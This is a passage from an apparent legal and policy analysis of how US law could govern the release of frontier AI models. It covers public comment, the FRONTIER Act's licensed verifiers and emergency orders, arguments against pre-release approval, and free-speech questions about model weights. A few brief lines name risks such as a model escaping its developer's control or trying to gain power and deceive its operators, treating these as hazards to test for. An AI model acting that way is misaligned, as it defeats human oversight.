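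American administrative law deals with this danger mainly by making officials give reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the commerce secretary's claim that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and had looked for a department to request it. The census decision did not go through notice and comment, but the challengers won because a court could compare the secretary's stated reason with the documents.

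The June directive to Anthropic would have been a good candidate for public comment and published reasons. The Commerce Department relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreign nationals from every country. Outsiders could examine this mismatch because Bloomberg published the letter four days later. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the department never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but called the facts "murky".

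Written reasons would also let a judge compare how the government treats different companies. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, and says the controls may be meant to punish Anthropic. The withheld records include 28 messages, dated June to September, that told AI labs which trusted partners could use a model early. The government says it is protecting confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to keep the names private, but weak grounds for withholding the criteria.

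Judges may look closely at approvals of frontier AI deployments even where national security is involved. Donohue (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, finds that courts have narrowed the APA's foreign affairs exception and defer less to the government on national security. A growing number of national security measures are subject to the Act, although many remain classified.

Written reasons are a weaker check when the agency approves an application. Section 555 of the APA requires an agency that denies a written application to state its grounds briefly, but it does not require the same for approvals. If officials approve Heron as a favour, the developer will not complain, and the file will contain only what the developer and the agency's staff have put there. A judge who reviewed the approval would find little evidence against it. Public comment would let a competitor or an independent tester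 add that evidence, and if the statute required replies, the agency would have to answer it. A company refused approval needs commenters less, because it can make its own case.

### Facts the agency lacks

Supporters of public comment can point to the limited expertise of some responsible agencies. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies charged with setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury, which has a leading role, knows about threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thinks it lacks the expertise to direct the government's response to AI.

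Even a well-staffed agency can miss what people in an industry know. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court reviewed a Food and Drug Administration rule requiring fish smokers to heat their products to fixed temperatures to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that the treatment would make smoked whitefish unsellable, and the agency had not answered them. It had also failed to disclose the scientific studies it relied on, so nobody could criticise them. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. The decision became widely cited for the principle that people can comment usefully only if the agency shows them its evidence.

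For AI, outsiders may know the most about the harm a refusal would cause. EFF cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts and executives said the June controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix software flaws. A tester can measure how well Heron can attack a water plant without learning how many hospitals would use it to protect their own systems.

An agency can collect much of this information without a public comment period, by hiring specialists or using outside assessors like those Tillipman proposes. But it then chooses whom to ask, and it may not know what it is missing. Suppose the agency's standard assumes that utilities can repair a software flaw within hours, but the manager of a small water utility knows that she cannot update her control software without cutting off the town's supply for two days. No official would think to call her, but an open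 invitation to comment gives her, or more likely her trade association, a chance to correct the mistake.

Her information bears on every model with strong hacking abilities, so she could submit it once, when the agency wrote its general standard. Comments on Heron in particular would be less informative unless outsiders could use the model, because most commenters would have only the developer's test results before release. They could usefully point out errors in the method or reasoning, but they could not discover new behaviour. The agency would probably learn more about Heron from early access for independent researchers than from a general call for comments.

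### A say for the people exposed to the risk

Protect Democracy believes that which models the government approves may be the most important policy question facing the White House. Yet Just Security notes that AI developers were the only outside group the June executive order included in designing the framework.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart explained in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975) why courts came to care about who takes part in agency decisions. Judges had traditionally seen agencies as carrying out choices Congress had already made. But many statutes require little more than that an agency act in the public interest, which leaves the agency to make the political choices itself. Courts responded by opening agency proceedings to a wider range of affected interests, making the proceedings a kind of substitute for the legislative process. Stewart doubted that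 this would work well, partly because an agency that hears every interest must still decide how much weight to give each.

An AI statute could easily leave the same gap. If Congress told the agency to approve models whose risks were "acceptable", the agency would have to decide how large a chance of a major cyberattack the country should tolerate in return for better software and medical research. Technical experts can help estimate that chance, but their expertise cannot settle whether the trade is worth making. If the agency only published its reasons, people could find out how officials had decided and perhaps vote accordingly some years later, but they could not influence the decision before it took effect.

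The reforms that critics propose do not fill this gap either, because they mostly protect against wrongful restriction. Conner wants court review and a possible congressional override when an administration restricts a model, and War on the Rocks would make the government prove that a restriction is justified. These safeguards do not help a parent who believes that the agency is about to approve something dangerous. She needs a chance to object before release, through public comment or something like it.

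A comment still gives her much less power than a vote, because the agency may consider her objection carefully and approve Heron anyway. She could also make most of her argument when the agency set its general limit on acceptable risk. Her claim to comment on Heron itself is strongest if the model can do something the agency didn't consider when setting that limit, because the public will have had no earlier chance to say whether it accepts that risk.

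## Public comment on general rules, separate decisions on each model

A middle position would let that parent comment on the rules for all frontier models and leave the judgement about Heron to specialists. The most detailed current version is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026.

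The bill requires no approval before release. Heron's developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and the government could stop the deployment only on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill still has to divide the work between general rules and decisions about particular models, and a stricter law could divide it the same way.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill-tracking site LegiScan listed no later action as of early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

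### What the public could comment on

The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of these models must publish a report on each one before or at release, and must tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

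A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, and section 3 requires all of them to go through notice and comment under section 553. Three are due within 180 days of enactment. The first sets the minimum content of safety frameworks, the second covers the licensing and supervision of verifiers, and the third defines which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The third rule matters to companies that update their models often, but a substantial change to Heron would require only a new report from its developer, not another round of public comment.

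The bill adopts all of section 553, including its exceptions, so the Under Secretary could still claim good cause to skip public comment on an urgent rule.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the office could meet the 180-day deadlines. The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions and gives it no budget or special hiring powers. The Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation.

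The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadlines. Large developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the rules are late, because section 4 already lists what a framework has to cover. But the Under Secretary can't license verifiers without the rules, and the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first suitable one is licensed. Each month's delay in the licensing rule would therefore tend to postpone verification by a month, while companies continued to release models.

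In the meantime, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this ban would apply immediately, although the market for verifiers would take years to set up.

### A threshold that can only go up

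The Under Secretary may raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but may not lower any of them. The same subsection requires her to set each threshold so that it captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances allow developers to build such models with less computing power, she would have to lower the computing threshold to capture them, which the subsection forbids.

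Suppose that in 2029 a company trains a model as capable as Heron with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half the threshold. The company would not have to publish a report on it, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, because the emergency power covers only frontier models as the bill defines them. A researcher could point this out in a comment, with evidence, but the Under Secretary would have to answer that only Congress can lower the threshold, so public comment on this question could only loosen the law.

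King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants the threshold to move in both directions. He would also have the law cover models that score high on dangerous-capability benchmarks, however little computing power they used. He objects that a developer counts as "very large" only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that had no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and never need a verifier.

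### Private verifiers

An organisation that wants to become a verifier applies to the Under Secretary with a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the organisation verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the organisation had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

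The developer chooses among the licensed verifiers and must give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill must also list that kind of incident, such as a model helping with a biological or cyber weapon or escaping its developer's control.

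The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven more days to say whether the planned response is enough. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

None of these steps has to happen before a launch. The verifier examines the company's whole safety system on its own schedule, so Heron could go on sale between two reports. A bad report does not take a model off the market either. Section 5 requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but not to carry them out, although the licensing rules might add that duty. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

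### Emergency orders with time limits

Section 8 allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model before or after its release, even without a referral from a verifier.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. Before issuing it, he must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, he must show the developer all the information he relied on and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

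A final order requires written findings of fact and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until he has decided the matter. If he hasn't issued one by day 45, the provisional order lapses and he can no longer do so. He also may not impose the same restriction again without materially different facts. The suspended model can then go back on sale, whereas models go unexamined when the government misses a rulemaking deadline.

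This would have improved on the government's handling of Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic received no details of the concern. The company would have received a written basis for the order and a hearing. But except on constitutional claims, courts could not have reviewed the order in time, because they may not review a provisional order until a final order exists, and the June controls lasted 18 days. A Secretary who suspended a model for six weeks and then let the order lapse might never have to defend his reasons in court. The government might not tell the public about the suspension, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

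Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same thing, might also have counted for less than expected. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly accessible in similar form only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so what rival models can do would not count under that exclusion. A lawyer could still argue that help available from any chatbot is "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

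Section 8 is meant to be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over an order that bypassed Section 8. But the June letter cited military-intelligence uses abroad. If officials sent a similar letter after the bill passed, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for it.

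### Heron under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the bill becomes law on January 1, 2027, and Heron's developer is very large.

The three rules are due by June 30, 2027. The Under Secretary publishes her proposals in the spring, and the parent, the virologist and the hospital comment. She answers the significant points and issues the rules on time. She licenses the first verifier on October 1, and the developer publishes its safety framework on January 1, 2028, as the law requires.

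Heron is ready in March 2028. The developer tests it against risk thresholds it chose itself, subject to whatever minimum the rules set, decides to release it, and publishes its report on the morning of the launch. The developer has to be on the government's register of large developers, but registration involves a fee and a form about its owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse registration on safety grounds. The developer doesn't need a verifier until October 1, so the law doesn't require a verifier to review Heron before launch.

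In November the new verifier finds that Heron can write working attack code for water plants, and that the safeguards against this are easy to bypass. It decides the risk is imminent and tells the Secretary two days later. He issues a provisional order without notice, and the developer turns Heron off. The developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and loses on day 38. On day 42 the Secretary issues a final order and publishes a redacted copy. The developer can now sue, or it can repair the safeguards and apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer such an application within 14 days.

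The public's only formal chance to comment came in the spring of 2027, about a year before Heron launched. The emergency procedure works quickly, but in this case it began eight months after people started using the model.

### Other proposals

The sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act from a longer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had the same test of benefits against risks. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have licensed the verifiers. The draft gave the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre in law and another three months to appoint its director, and authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out.

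The sponsors released the draft on June 4 to gather input from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's limits on state law, according to King, and the sponsors narrowed those limits within seven weeks. That was faster than most rulemakings, but nothing required the sponsors to respond to the comments they received.

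OpenAI published a blueprint in the same week as the draft. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. She also notes that the blueprint leaves out notice and comment, although it expects CAISI to keep revising requirements that bind companies. In her view, open consultation would help prevent capture and let companies plan ahead. The blueprint is a company's proposal and has no bill number.

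Two other proposals would allow models that fail testing to be blocked. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, would require vetting by either CAISI or private verifiers and keep any model that failed from the public. A missed review deadline is much more serious under such a rule. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and hold up safe ones if it counts as rejection.

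An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme and would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

### The judgement the public cannot see

The main objection to the middle position is that people can comment on the rules, but the decision they care about happens later and in private. ARI makes part of this argument when it says the FRONTIER Act leaves the cost-benefit analysis of releasing a risky model to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release it.

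The same problem applies to the verifiers' tests. If a laboratory warned that a weapons test missed dangerous answers in languages other than English, the Under Secretary could reply that each verifier chooses its own tests. Those tests appear in the verifier's licence application, on which the public has no right to comment.

Comparing benefits and risks is even harder to leave to a private firm. Suppose a verifier estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that Heron will contribute to an attack causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, which is small next to the value of a widely used model. If the verifier estimates the same chance that Heron will contribute to an engineered epidemic that kills ten million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. The bill has no rule for weighing those lives against cheaper software and faster medical research, or for deciding whether a small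 chance of an enormous disaster should count for more than its expected loss. Two competent verifiers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether Heron's benefits outweigh its risks, and the developer chooses which verifier to hire.

Supporters reply that Congress would settle the standard in public and leave only the methods to specialists. Fathom, which has spent two years developing the idea of licensed verifiers, says the bill sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and holds both developers and verifiers to it. It thinks trying to write perfect rules and fix them in place would fail because the technology changes too fast. King adds that verifiers would compete on their reputations and could lose their licences for biased or shoddy work. Verifiers would also see unredacted evidence that commenters are unlikely to get.

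That is a good answer to the complaint about test methods. If the laboratory is right about the language problem, a verifier can change its test in a week, while the agency would need a new rule. Competition is less reassuring. King expects developers to avoid slow or expensive verifiers, but they would have the same reason to avoid strict ones, and it could take a disaster to show that a lenient verifier was wrong.

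The reply doesn't address how to weigh lives against benefits, because "benefits outweigh risks" leaves that question open, and technical skill gives a verifier no special authority to answer it. The bill offers a partial remedy. The licensing rule must set minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use them to specify which benefits count, how to treat very unlikely disasters, and what probability of mass death is too high whatever the benefits. The public could then comment on those choices before any verifier applied them to Heron. But the bill doesn't require her to do this, and with 180 days to write the rule, she would have good reason to leave out the hardest questions.

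## The case against requiring approval at all

The FRONTIER Act would leave release decisions to developers except in an emergency, and several analysts at free-market think tanks want developers to keep those decisions permanently. These analysts think requiring approval before release would do more harm than good, whether or not the public could comment.

### What a gate would cost

Officials who can block a product can demand something in return for approving it. Heron's developer has spent heavily on training and earns nothing until the agency approves the model, so it will accept many demands. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a commentary for the James Madison Institute, expects the demands to grow. One administration might ask for proof that the model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal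 policy. Loesel thinks China's algorithm registry developed this way, starting as a light requirement before regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

China is an imperfect warning because its government controlled the media long before it regulated AI. The promises Anthropic made to the government while Fable 5 was off the market are a more relevant example. Outsiders don't know whether officials demanded those promises, but a company in that position would find it hard to refuse.

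The harm from delay is also easy to miss. If the agency approves Heron and criminals use it to shut down a water plant, Congress will hold hearings and officials may lose their jobs. If the agency holds Heron back for six months and attackers get into a hospital through a flaw Heron would have found, nobody will connect the attack with the delay. Even an honest official therefore has a reason to wait. This problem applies mostly to products nobody has used yet. When the government took away Fable 5, which people were already using, security experts complained at once.

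*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, adds that established companies can absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than start-ups. Lyons writes that economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Licensed companies would also have to standardise their products to meet the requirements, which would leave them fewer ways to compete. How much the cost of compliance matters depends on who needs a licence. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for the tests, but a university that modifies someone else's model might not be able to.

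Lyons also doubts that approval would work. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its risks, even when they are complex. A language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs, and it has dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers still can't stop their own models from hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact. He concludes that a government certificate would give people "at most a false sense of security".

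That is a good reason not to certify any model as safe in general. It is a weaker objection to testing for one specific danger, since a tester can check whether Heron writes attack code for water plants without predicting everything else it might do. Lyons himself accepts that certification could reduce some risks.

### Liability, industry standards and voluntary tests

Lyons would rely on companies' own incentives, backed by lawsuits. His example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from the public in April 2026 after the company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, or to give a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, access to it through Project Glasswing to help them improve their defences.

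If a model causes harm, the victims could sue. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, and knows its own model better than a regulator does. The industry could learn from each case which capabilities and design choices lead to injuries, and base its standards on that experience. Lyons admits this would be slower and messier than licensing, but he prefers it because practitioners could keep revising the standards and because it is less likely to protect incumbents from new competitors.

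Loesel wants CAISI to continue its voluntary evaluations, which require no new law. Developers would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release so that the government could identify threats and prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this since 2024, and many of the other leading labs signed up in May 2026.

Other opponents of licensing would regulate what people do with AI instead of the models themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticizes Washington for turning to sanctions and trade controls when, by the government's own account, the misconduct was fraudulent access to models and chip smuggling. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that rules on use can burden companies as much as rules on models, and often more, and cites the EU's AI Act and several state bills as evidence.

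The Cato Institute makes many of the same criticisms but reaches a more moderate conclusion. It considers drug-style approval deeply flawed for a fast-moving technology, yet thinks the improvised system of 2026 was worse, because an agency working under a statute would at least have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Cato asks Congress for a law limited to significant risks, with firm checks on regulators. It does not say whether that law should let anyone block a release.

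Cato's comparison exposes a weakness in the argument about leverage. Lyons and Loesel warned in May against creating an approval requirement, but in June officials used export controls to stop Fable 5 without one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, commenting on a White House request to Anthropic over Mythos, blames such improvisation on the lack of a law. It also objects to letting private companies decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. Opponents of approval can answer that Congress should also restrict officials' other powers, such as export controls, but that would take a statute, so they could no longer defend having none.

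### Whether releasing a model is speech

Opponents also argue that requiring approval could violate the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to speak is a prior restraint, so if releasing a frontier model is speech, requiring approval for the release is one too.

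The leading cases on whether the First Amendment protects computer code began with a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version that programmers write and read, because cryptographers use code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The court did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also protected. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding. Two other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers source code. One of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed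 at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read and are mainly used to make a machine do something. For the same reason, he rejects the argument that weights are a kind of scientific data. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think courts would probably protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss. Their view seems the better reading of the cases. However, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and the CDT (2024), a digital rights group, has warned the government that it may need to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment.

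Whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes is a harder question. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two rights that the Supreme Court has recognised, the right of Americans to receive ideas from any source and the right of publishers to choose what to include. In his view, a developer makes the same kind of choice as a publisher when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. Peter Salib's law review article *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) places AI outputs in categories that get less protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle. It is hard to see whose message that is, since the user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree with it.

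Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's text as the speech of the person using it. On that view, refusing to license Heron restricts its users' speech even if the weights are not speech. Rozenshtein similarly concedes that the government could not ban a video game merely because the First Amendment does not cover its object code. He adds that most people use AI models over the internet and do not need the weights. A ban on publishing weights is therefore easier to defend than a ban on offering the model at all.

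### Freedman and the comment period

If a court did treat approval as a licence to speak, the agency would have to decide quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Maryland system that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. An exhibitor who lost before the board had to go to court and prove that the First Amendment protected the film. He could not show it while the case was pending, and nothing guaranteed a prompt ruling.

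Under *Freedman*, a censor must, within a short, stated period, either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film, and must carry the burden of proof there. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest time compatible with sound judicial procedure. The court must then reach a final decision promptly. The requirement of clear standards comes from other cases, such as *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), which concerned a march held without a permit.

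Three years after *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied that decision to Chicago's film censorship ordinance in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*. The Court held that the ordinance violated the exhibitors' rights because the censors could take 50 to 57 days to complete their process and the city had not provided for a prompt court decision afterward.

Suppose Heron's developer applies for a licence on March 1. The agency immediately opens a 30-day comment period, then takes another 30 days to study the comments and answer the significant ones. It decides on April 30, before any judge has seen the case. With a 60-day comment period, the decision would come at the end of May. Reading the comments carefully would help the agency survive arbitrary-and-capricious review, but every extra week would weaken its position under *Freedman*.

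The Chicago case does not set a 50-day limit. The ordinance failed partly because it did not provide for a prompt court decision, and the government could argue that testing a frontier model takes longer than watching a film. The conflict also arises only when the public comments on a specific product. Comment on general standards takes place before any developer applies, and it may make the standards clearer. An agency that wanted comments on Heron itself could collect them while the developer was still testing the model, then decide soon after the application arrived.

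Emergency powers raise the same problem. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days, close to Chicago's timetable, but the bill lets developers bring constitutional claims in the meantime.

### Two replies to the constitutional objection

Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive a free-speech challenge. They believe the *Freedman* safeguards would not apply if the rule is content-neutral, meaning it does not depend on what anyone says. A test of whether Heron tries to gain power or deceive its operators might count as content-neutral because it concerns conduct. The government would then have to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. Courts have upheld several software restrictions on similar grounds, including one on files for making guns.

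A test of whether Heron gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on what Heron writes, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which would require the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an organisation to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the reasoning to extend to biological weapons but fear that some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract.

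*Holder* supports Mark and Scher's argument less than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to listed groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that safety training can affect a model's other answers, including their political slant, so a mandatory test might alter lawful speech. The page introducing their work, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the subject as outside the supervising team's expertise and the analysis as a starting point.

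The other reply does not depend on predicting what courts will do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible. If Congress adds deadlines and quick court review, the agency loses some time on each application, even if judges later decide that weights are not speech. Without those safeguards, it may lose the whole system if judges decide that weights are speech. The safeguards would also meet part of Cato's complaint about officials who act without giving reasons or allowing appeals. They would not answer Lyons, who objects to the cost of approval and doubts its value even when officials behave well.

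### Weights that nobody can recall

Liability and voluntary standards work by correction. When something goes wrong, someone pays and the next release is safer. That can work for a model sold online, which the developer can repair or switch off, but it works much less well for open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish. Users can retrain the model for purposes the developer never intended, and Just Security reports that opponents of open release fear the built-in safeguards will disappear.

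Courts cannot easily help once files have been published. In 2018 the State Department settled a lawsuit over its rule requiring approval before posting gun files online, and several states tried to stop the files from going up. Blackman (2020), a lawyer for the company that made them, recalls arguing four emergency motions in four courts over five days. He won three, and the fourth court blocked the settlement. The courts moved about as fast as they could, but the files were already online.

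Liability also works poorly for very large disasters. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets publishes weights that have a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims would also have to trace the damage to weights that attackers had modified and run on their own computers. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, but they would then need an insurer's approval before release.

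Lyons's point about uncertainty is a further problem for liability. If nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, a developer cannot estimate its future legal costs either. And if a lawsuit reveals a dangerous capability only after an engineered epidemic, the information comes too late to be much use.

Defenders of open weights also have strong arguments. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that open-source software supports most of the internet and much of the government's work. Tech Policy Press agrees that open models promote competition because businesses can adapt them cheaply, but argues that the federal risk review should cover them. It attributes their exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that some bills in Congress would make it a crime even to download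 an unlicensed model.

These benefits justify open release of most models, but if a model could help cause mass deaths, they do not show that its developer alone should decide whether to release it. Requiring approval only for the weights of such models is also easier to defend in court than a general requirement, since weights have the weaker claim to be speech and people could still use the models online. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has described a less drastic option called staged release, in which developers widen access gradually while they study the effects. Outsiders could then test Heron online for some months before its developer published the weights.

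An American licensing requirement would not stop a laboratory in China from publishing equally capable weights, which Americans could also download. So for open models, approval may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The delay is worth having if utilities, hospitals and vaccine makers use it to prepare.

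## How long rulemaking takes and how fast models change

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how long it lasts. Opponents of public comment argue that AI models change faster than an agency can write rules about them, and Mark and Scher give enough figures to compare the two timelines.

### A 240-day calendar

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, conducts both White House reviews that a significant rule must pass. Any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year counts as significant. Mark and Scher put that threshold at $200 million, but President Trump has since restored the lower figure, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations*. A rule on frontier models would meet either threshold.

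Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for each of the two reviews. With 60 days of public comment, the top of the usual range, the total is 240 days. If the AI agency had sent OIRA a finished draft of its weapons test on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, the reviews and comment period could have lasted until February 21, 2027.

| Step | Days | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA reviews the proposal | 90 | September 24, 2026 |
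| The public comments | 60 | November 23, 2026 |
| OIRA reviews the final rule | 90 | February 21, 2027 |

Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule with such a large economic effect generally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, which would be April 22. If the agency allowed 180 days for comments, as it might for a complex rule, it would not publish the rule until June 21, 2027. Neither date allows for the time the agency needs to draft the proposal or answer the comments.

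OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, when the research group Epoch AI compared that model with Fable 5.2. All these models would have reached the public before the comment period closed.

OIRA often finishes early. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* counts 449 rule reviews in 2025 and puts the typical length at about two and a half months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer comparison, because it licenses a dangerous technology and is now rewriting many of its licensing rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) puts the average review at 70 days as of September 1, which seems to include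 four unfinished reviews. The 20 completed reviews averaged 63 days. Half took less than 50 days, but four took more than 90, and the longest took 211. A final rule on credit ratings had been waiting for 358 days.

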